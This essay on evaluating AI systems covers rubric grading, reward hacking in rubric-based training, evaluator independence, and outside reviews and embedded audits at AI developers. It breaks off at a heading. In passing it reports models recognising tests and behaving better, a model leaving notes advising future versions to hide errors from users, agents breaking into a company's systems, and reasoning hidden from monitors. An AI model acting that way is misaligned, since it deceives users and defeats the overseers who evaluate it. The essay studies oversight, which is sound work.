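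Marking changed what the participants wanted. Five thought of new criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which people need criteria to mark outputs but also need to mark outputs to find out what their criteria are.

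Participants also sometimes agreed on a rule but meant different things by it. They all wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another that it should list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and so suited only the second.

The participants were developers working on a low-stakes task, and physicians may have firmer views about chest pain. Still, the finding is mostly a reason to change the order of work. One participant thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria, and a developer could ask the same of doctors. Automated grading also makes late changes easier. When a physician rewords a criterion, the program can re-mark all the old answers the same day, whereas human markers would have to start over.

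It is harder to tell whether a change is an improvement. Relaxing a rule about proper nouns does no harm, but a physician who reads a hundred answers without a certain warning might gradually come to see the warning as optional, and would then loosen the standard to fit what the model already does. To guard against this, a developer could keep the old versions of each criterion and ask a physician who hasn't seen the answers to approve any change that makes the test easier.

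### When graders and specialists part ways

Before the teaching chatbot study, its first author had compared specialists with an automated grader in two other fields. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each specialist read 25 questions from their field and chose the better of two answers to each. GPT-4 did the same.

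GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with both groups by four points but lowered its agreement with lay people.

The explanations are more worrying than the percentages. GPT-4 often failed to flag advice that specialists considered wrong or harmful. One psychologist, for example, objected strongly to an answer that gave the user a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists often preferred short answers that a worried patient could take in.

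This objection to rubrics is weaker than it appears, because GPT-4 had to judge which answer was better or more accurate without a rubric. It is much easier to judge whether an answer suggests a diagnosis on the basis of vague symptoms, and a psychologist can write that question once. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

The reply works only for mistakes that somebody foresaw. If a model makes a new kind of mistake, the rubric has no criterion for it and nothing directs the grader to check for it. The mistake is even easier to miss in a polished answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on models that took the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. The examining committee noted that the most advanced models' rulings could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. However, the models failed the written judgment, and the automated marks differed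 substantially from the committee's.

### What happens to a real dispute

Experts who write a standard together must also decide what to do when they disagree. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The rate was 25.8% for criteria on emergency referrals and 30% for criteria on asking for more context.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that most of this disagreement depended on the particular case. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they marked, explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual markers hardly changed the rate of disagreement. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other. The criterion the physicians were applying explained at most 7% of the disagreement, so wording the criteria better would probably help only a little.

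One cause of disagreement, missing or ambiguous information, does look fixable. Physicians had labelled some of the conversations according to why they were uncertain. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out information or contained an ambiguous phrase as when it had no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests test writers could avoid some disputes by adding the missing details, such as a patient's age or other medicines. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so most disputes would remain.

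Suppose six out of ten physicians want a chatbot to send every child with a bump on the head to hospital, and the other four think this would needlessly frighten parents and fill emergency departments. The developer can adopt the majority's criterion, give it fewer points or drop it, but in each case the final score won't show that the doctors disagreed. HealthBench Consensus has this weakness because OpenAI kept only the criteria that most reviewers accepted. This made the test more reliable, but it also removed some of the questions on which a patient might most want to know that doctors are divided.

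A developer can show the dispute by publishing the individual votes or by calculating a separate score for each group of experts. OpenAI released its physicians' individual judgments, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to study them. But even when the votes are published, someone still has to decide what a chatbot should tell the parent.

### Training a model on the rubric

A developer can also use a rubric to train a model. The model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula for the reward:

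r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and each c is one of the K criteria. The grader gives the answer a score s on each criterion, and the weight w sets how much that criterion counts. This is the same sum as in the chest pain example, before dividing by 18.

The method appeals to developers in fields such as medicine and law, where a program can't simply compare an answer with a key. Research on it is very recent. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

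The small training run in *Autorubric* produced modest gains. The model's average score on its training questions rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell during the last two. On 81 questions outside the training set, it rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This second gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 questions to choose the best of ten versions of the model. The score also measures only how well the answers satisfied the rubric, and an expert might not have preferred the trained model's answers.

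Yazdani and colleagues try to get more information from the same criteria by replacing the sum with a method from exam statistics, which treats the whole pattern of right and wrong answers as evidence of a student's ability. They treat the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence of an answer's quality, and give more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. A small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with a standard method, averaged over four sets of questions. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which might not hold for a rubric that rewards both caution and directness.

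Training also makes the grader's mistakes more serious. In the invented example with 100 answers, the expert passed 85 and the grader passed 80. The grader's figure is still a close estimate of how good the model is, because some of its mistakes cancel out. In training they don't cancel in the same way, since the model learns from the score of each answer. If the grader regularly passes a certain type of bad answer, the model is rewarded for writing it and will learn to do so more often.

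A model can learn the wrong behavior even from a grader that never makes a mistake. Suppose many rubrics give points for advising the user to see a doctor if symptoms get worse. The model can earn those points by adding that advice to every reply, even one about a paper cut. Its score goes up, but users learn to ignore the advice. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was supposed to measure.

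*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes reward hacking as overfitting to a single, brittle version of a rubric. One remedy would be to generate varied criteria for each question from general principles, so that no single phrase always earns points. A language model can write these criteria easily, but physicians would have to check whether they make medical sense, and keep checking as the model being trained finds new ways to collect points. This would take up some of the time the rubric was supposed to save.

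## The case for keeping those who test apart from those who build

A physician who writes criteria for a model and later checks whether the trained model is safe is partly checking their own work. If they forgot a dangerous kind of answer when writing the criteria, they may well overlook it again in the check. Some people therefore criticize the overlap between the physicians behind ChatGPT Health and those who worked on HealthBench. They want testers who had no part in building the system. They also want to keep developers out of test design, because even an honest developer who knows a test well can build a model that suits it.

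### The self-review threat

Accountants already have detailed rules about this. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics 2026* is based on an international code, and British chartered accountants have had to follow it since July 2026. It uses the term "self-review threat" for the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement, made by themselves or by a colleague at the same firm, when their current work relies on it.

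Before an accounting firm sells another service to a company it audits, it has to consider whether the results will affect the accounts or the controls behind them, and whether the audit team will then evaluate or rely on that work. Designing the company's accounting software is a typical example of a service that raises both concerns. If the client is a public interest entity, such as a listed company, the firm cannot provide such a service, because under the code no safeguard can sufficiently reduce the threat to the audit's independence. For other clients, giving the two jobs to different staff may be enough.

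As an exception, auditors may recommend fixes for problems they come across during an audit, as long as the client makes the management decisions.

The code's two questions are easy to apply to AI evaluators, although it was not written for them. A nuclear specialist who helped build a classifier for dangerous questions should not certify it, and neither should a colleague from the same laboratory. A specialist who tested the classifier, reported which questions it missed and left the repair to the developer would probably be acceptable. But in some fields very few people know enough to do either job, so a strict rule would force a developer to choose between a better classifier and a better test of it.

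### How a developer can build to a test

Developers can fit a model to a test without training it on any of the questions, by trying many versions during development and keeping the ones that score well. Suppose ten versions are equally good, each able to answer half of all questions of a certain type. On a test with 100 such questions, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the ten will score about 58 on average. The developer keeps that version and reports 58, but it would score about 50 on new questions. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but a developer may also select among versions many more times, which makes it larger.

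The usual defence is a holdout set, a group of questions that the tester keeps from the developer. If a model does much better on questions its developer has seen than on equally hard holdout questions, the developer has probably fitted the model to the test, intentionally or not.

Inspectors use surprise for a similar reason. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on audits from other industries. In one study of 205 NHS hospitals in England, patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. In another, unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems. The same is probably true of AI companies, where a tester can surprise a developer with new questions but needs an appointment to interview its staff.

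Holdout questions are also hard to keep secret. Unless the tester has a private copy of the model, running the test sends the questions through the developer's servers, and the tester has to trust the developer not to collect them.

### Money, method, access and publication

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the evaluation, who chooses what to test and how, who decides what the evaluator sees, and who decides what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

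The best evidence concerns who pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when the government paid them from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Who chooses the auditor also seems to matter. Car owners who can pick their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and testing stations that fail too many cars lose customers.

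A company can influence an audit of its own product by helping to frame the questions. The recruitment software company Pymetrics did this in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". An auditor may carry out such an audit carefully and still miss the most important problem because none of the questions covered it.

Even when auditors are given access, the people they audit can control what they see. An analysis of factory audits that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out found that they omitted several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Audited companies can also control what the public learns. HireVue, a recruitment software company, managed the public communication about its own audit and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results.

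Raji and colleagues argue that if a company picks and pays its auditor, sets the audit's scope and access, and has few obligations afterwards, the audit may be practically the same as an internal one. Their evidence comes mostly from pollution, cars and finance, where an inspector can often compare a report with a physical measurement or a bank record. Evaluators of AI systems seldom have anything so definite to check against, which probably gives a friendly evaluator more room to be lenient.

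### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a specialist typically needs several hours to solve one. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in common online editors. Many people therefore assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

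OpenAI had commissioned the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. On 20 December 2024, the company announced its o3 model and claimed that it could solve just over a quarter of them, when the next-best model managed about 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper published the same day. A LessWrong post drew attention to the connection in early 2025.

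Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of Epoch's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them didn't know.

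Epoch's early descriptions of the holdout set were inconsistent. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that there was a set OpenAI hadn't seen, while the institute's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing one. Epoch later described a set of 50 problems, not yet final, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging muddled. Withholding only the solutions offers less protection than withholding the questions too, because a company could hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

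According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally. One of the mathematicians replied under the LessWrong post that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check it. OpenAI could also use the problems to choose between versions of a model without breaking a promise not to train on them.

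#### What the funding changed

By funding the test, OpenAI gained ownership of it, access to most of the answers and a say in when the public learned who had paid. Its competitors had none of these advantages. The mathematicians also lost the chance to decide whether to write problems for OpenAI. Some commenters on LessWrong thought contributors had meant to help warn the world about dangerous abilities and had instead given a developer a target.

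Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. One commenter roughly estimated that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million. Without a developer's money, it might have been much smaller or never built. The case therefore supports early disclosure and a proper holdout set more than it supports refusing all joint funding. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly.

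The case does not show that OpenAI cheated. The company denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the reported score was genuine, but said the institute could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch later tested the released version of o3 and got a lower score. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the original figure was probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power.

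Such gaps can have other causes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, and that the two organisations used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. Given these differences, we can't tell from the lower score whether o3 benefited from OpenAI's access.

#### The 2026 correction

FrontierMath also contained errors that no funding rule would have fixed. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

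The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The errors affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, about four times the cautious estimate.

Secrecy may have made the errors harder to find. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, so outside mathematicians can't check the rest the way outsiders can check HealthBench's public criteria. Testers who hide their questions from developers also hide them from most of the people who could correct them. They could reduce this problem by paying a second group of specialists, under a confidentiality agreement, to solve the questions without seeing the answers.

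### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also review a developer's argument that its model is safe, as METR did in 2026 for two of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6.

The first report was about sabotage, meaning that the model might act against the people using it and so contribute to a catastrophe. METR read an unredacted version and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaves as intended, because Opus 4.6 might recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. Keeping the test questions hidden does not fully solve this problem, because a model may recognise a test even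 if nobody at the company has seen it.

The second review, from May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked an intermediate stage, in which a model speeds up AI research considerably before it can do all of it.

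METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluation results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

This example shows why independence is useful. A company that believes its model is safe has little reason to look for faults in an argument that reaches the right conclusion. But if Anthropic used the same weak argument for a more capable model, the conclusion might be wrong. An employee could have noticed the same faults, but would have found them harder to publish.

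METR still depended on Anthropic for the non-public material behind both reviews. Someone with only the published summary of the survey would have been unlikely to notice the miscounted answer. The reviews also came too late to influence the original decision to release Opus 4.6, which was already in use. METR said in the sabotage review that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

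This case even has a small self-review problem. METR relied partly on its own evaluations, and it recommended that future surveys use a larger sample and more detailed answer options. If Anthropic follows this advice and METR reviews the next report, METR will be judging a survey it helped improve. This would probably be acceptable under the accountants' exception, since the advice came out of the review and Anthropic decides what to do with it.

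### Proposals for outside audit

Supporters of separate testing want arrangements that rely less on a developer's goodwill. Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that auditors be paid from a central fund. They also suggest an oversight board that sets standards, disciplines bad auditors, and could require auditors to rotate or stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The public could report harm to a national database, as patients and doctors already do for medicines, and these reports could be used to decide which systems to audit first.

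They would also narrow the questions. An auditor may not know where to start in finding out whether a platform is biased, but can investigate whether its advertising system breaks a particular section of housing law.

The model for an AI oversight board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as audits, and Andersen feared losing a lucrative client. There is some evidence that the board helps. In one study, auditors it could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of which audited foreign companies. But American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so a similar board for AI would leave evaluators financially dependent on developers unless it came with a central fund.

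A group led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute made a more recent proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for private auditors to verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced developers, using extensive non-public information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

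The group proposes four levels of assurance to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. The group recommends this level as a minimum for all advanced developers. It recommends the second, in which auditors see more and take fewer of the company's statements on trust, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the group considers the third and fourth levels infeasible for now.

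Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. Auditors would choose their own measures, disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and working for a developer. The group also wants a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the accounting board, that could withdraw accreditation. It is less definite about money, and says only that people should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

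Several members of the group work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which might gain from a larger market for audits. These members also know from experience what developers refuse to show. Raji and colleagues offer stronger evidence on who should pay the auditor, while Brundage and colleagues are more specific about what an auditor of an advanced AI company would need to see.

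### What outsiders miss without access

The main objection to strict separation is that people who are too far removed from a system test it badly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They are most concerned about false negatives, where evaluators miss a model's dangerous ability.

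Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change all of its internal workings.

The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. With access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator could see how likely that answer is after asking once. Further training helps when a model refuses to answer. If a model won't explain how to make a poison, a black-box evaluator may not know whether it lacks the knowledge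 or has merely learned to refuse, but an evaluator who can train the refusal away can find out.

Evaluators also need background information. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full internal reports, evaluators could check such an assurance and see whether a low score meant the model was harmless or the company hadn't tested it very hard.

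Evaluators often have little time as well. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with less than three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

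Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access to a model. Evaluators could use the model's probabilities to work out details of its design, and a leaked list of ways around the safeguards would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with expiring accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that allow deeper tests without handing over the model. They would set the level of access according to the risk, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access where a release depends on the result.

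The case rests on earlier research and published evaluation reports. It does not include an experiment in which two teams tested the same model with different access, so it is hard to say how many dangerous abilities current evaluators miss.

People can see a great deal of a system without having helped to build it, so the objection doesn't defeat the argument for separation. Financial auditors, for example, read a company's confidential records but may not design its accounting software. But closeness to a developer carries risks even for evaluators who build nothing. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, in which inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Accountants call this a familiarity threat. Under ICAEW's code, the partner in charge of auditing a public interest entity must step down after seven years and stay away for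 five.

Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and studies of mandatory rotation have found mixed results. The accountants' code allows a regulator to exempt firms with too few qualified people from rotation. AI evaluation is a much younger field, and a developer that had to change its evaluators regularly might soon run out of qualified ones.

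## The case for independent evaluators working inside the developer

Supporters of embedded evaluation agree that people shouldn't test a system they helped to build, but they think most outside evaluators have too little access to the developer. Someone who has never used the developer's internal systems may not even know what to ask for. An embedded evaluator works at the company for weeks or months and can look things up there, but is paid by another organisation. Supporters argue that embedded evaluators can remain independent if their contracts let them choose the methods, draw their own conclusions and publish them.

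Some problems can be found only by evaluators working inside the developer. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. A tester who receives only the finished model can't search its training for such notes. Since a model may also recognise a test and behave better, evaluators could learn more from records of its everyday use at the company than from another test, and those records are seldom shared outside the company.

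The length of evaluators' time on site also matters. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating, but Reuters reported that they stayed for six, spread over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data and received more complete transcripts only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have written their report without them.

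### The comparison with bank supervisors

The current schemes go back to an essay Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

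A bank's accounts show little about how carefully it approves loans, but a supervisor working inside the bank can pull a loan file and question the person who signed it. Similarly, an AI company may mention in its safety report that it monitors its agents, and an embedded evaluator could check how often anyone reads the alerts.

But bank supervisors work for a public authority, and banks don't choose or dismiss them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

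Others worry that there are too few evaluators. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, whereas Anthropic has let in six people from METR. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with what an employee would normally read, and to leave many areas unreviewed. He still prefers this arrangement to none, and suggests judging Anthropic by whether it lets in more evaluators as its models become more capable.

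The comparison also helps explain why evaluators care so much about publication. A bank supervisor who finds a serious problem can report it to an authority with legal powers over the bank, even if the public never hears of it. METR has no such authority behind it, so if Anthropic ignores a warning, METR can do little except tell other people.

### The METR pilot of early 2026

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March, shows how much the terms of publication can vary even when access is good. The companies gave METR access to their internal models and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the models were improving. METR first wrote a private report for each company. It didn't need the companies' approval for the joint public report, but sent them a draft a week before publication.

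Each company had the right to leave the pilot without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of any of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers might never have known that it took part.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR disclosed this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR explained that it depends on good relations with the companies, so it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to the assessment. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

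One METR employee and one Redwood employee came closer to embedding when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to disclose those redactions on their own.

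In this respect the terms were worse than in the spring, although the evaluators saw more of OpenAI's internal systems. Companies may well ask for more control over publication when they give evaluators more access, in which case the public gains less from that access than the evaluators do.

### September pledges and October negotiations

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" over their findings, though companies could protect sensitive information. It also said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest.

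Later that month, leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not specify how to carry it out. Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, asking for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

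Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous to evaluators in private talks than in their public statements. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. The sources were anonymous, and both companies objected to parts of the description.

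Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had seen a contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

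The companies feared that an evaluator would take trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an engineer may be less open about a failed test when a colleague is listening, and an organisation like METR, which works with several developers, would need a separate team for each.

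Neither measure solves the harder problem that trade secrets and evidence of danger are often the same information. If a new training method makes a model suddenly more capable, an evaluator has to understand the method to judge the risk. But the developer has a strong reason to keep the method out of the report, since a competitor could copy it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its scheme for independent evaluators on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather give evaluators deep access and let them share evidence and conclusions with the public. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and who understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to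 have the goals its developer wants.

Reuters describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
- The top tier combines employee-like access with similar publication rights.

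The six METR employees in the top tier have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. METR plans to describe the limits of its access and scope in its report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

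Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. Excluding architecture might matter for safety, because evaluators often rely on the reasoning a model writes out to judge whether a monitor can catch it planning something harmful. If a new design let a model do more of that reasoning without writing it down, the monitor would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might trust the monitor too much.

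SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, and can publish only with approval. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most fields, since a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic requires approval because of SecureBio's tier, not because of the subject. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid a quarrel now.

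Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is also in the early stages of working with Anthropic. The planned work includes testing and attacking models. Anthropic has also held early discussions with Hugging Face.

A review that METR staff published five days later under the old terms best shows the difference the new ones make. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could redact the review or stop its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That reflects well on Anthropic in this case, but a blocked review never appears, so readers can't tell whether a developer with a veto has blocked others, a doubt they don't have when the developer has no veto.

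### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced the first phase of its safety agreement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation's access depends on the question it is there to answer. The newsletter thezvi reproduces much of the detail.

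#### Apollo Research

Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They are to find out whether a model could covertly work against its developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo has divided this into four claims to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
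3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

To check the claim about training, Apollo can examine training runs alongside the model's reasoning and rewards. If a model earned a high reward after deceiving its grader, training may have reinforced deception. The claim about internal use depends on different evidence, such as behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

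UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but again not merely because the evidence looks bad. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

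Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo might establish this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having unverified remarks published, but it makes problems that left no written record hard to report.

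#### METR and Transluce

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run, read records of the model's attempts and see what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on its scope.

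Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended are, and what they miss. The first assessment takes six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.

#### Goodfire

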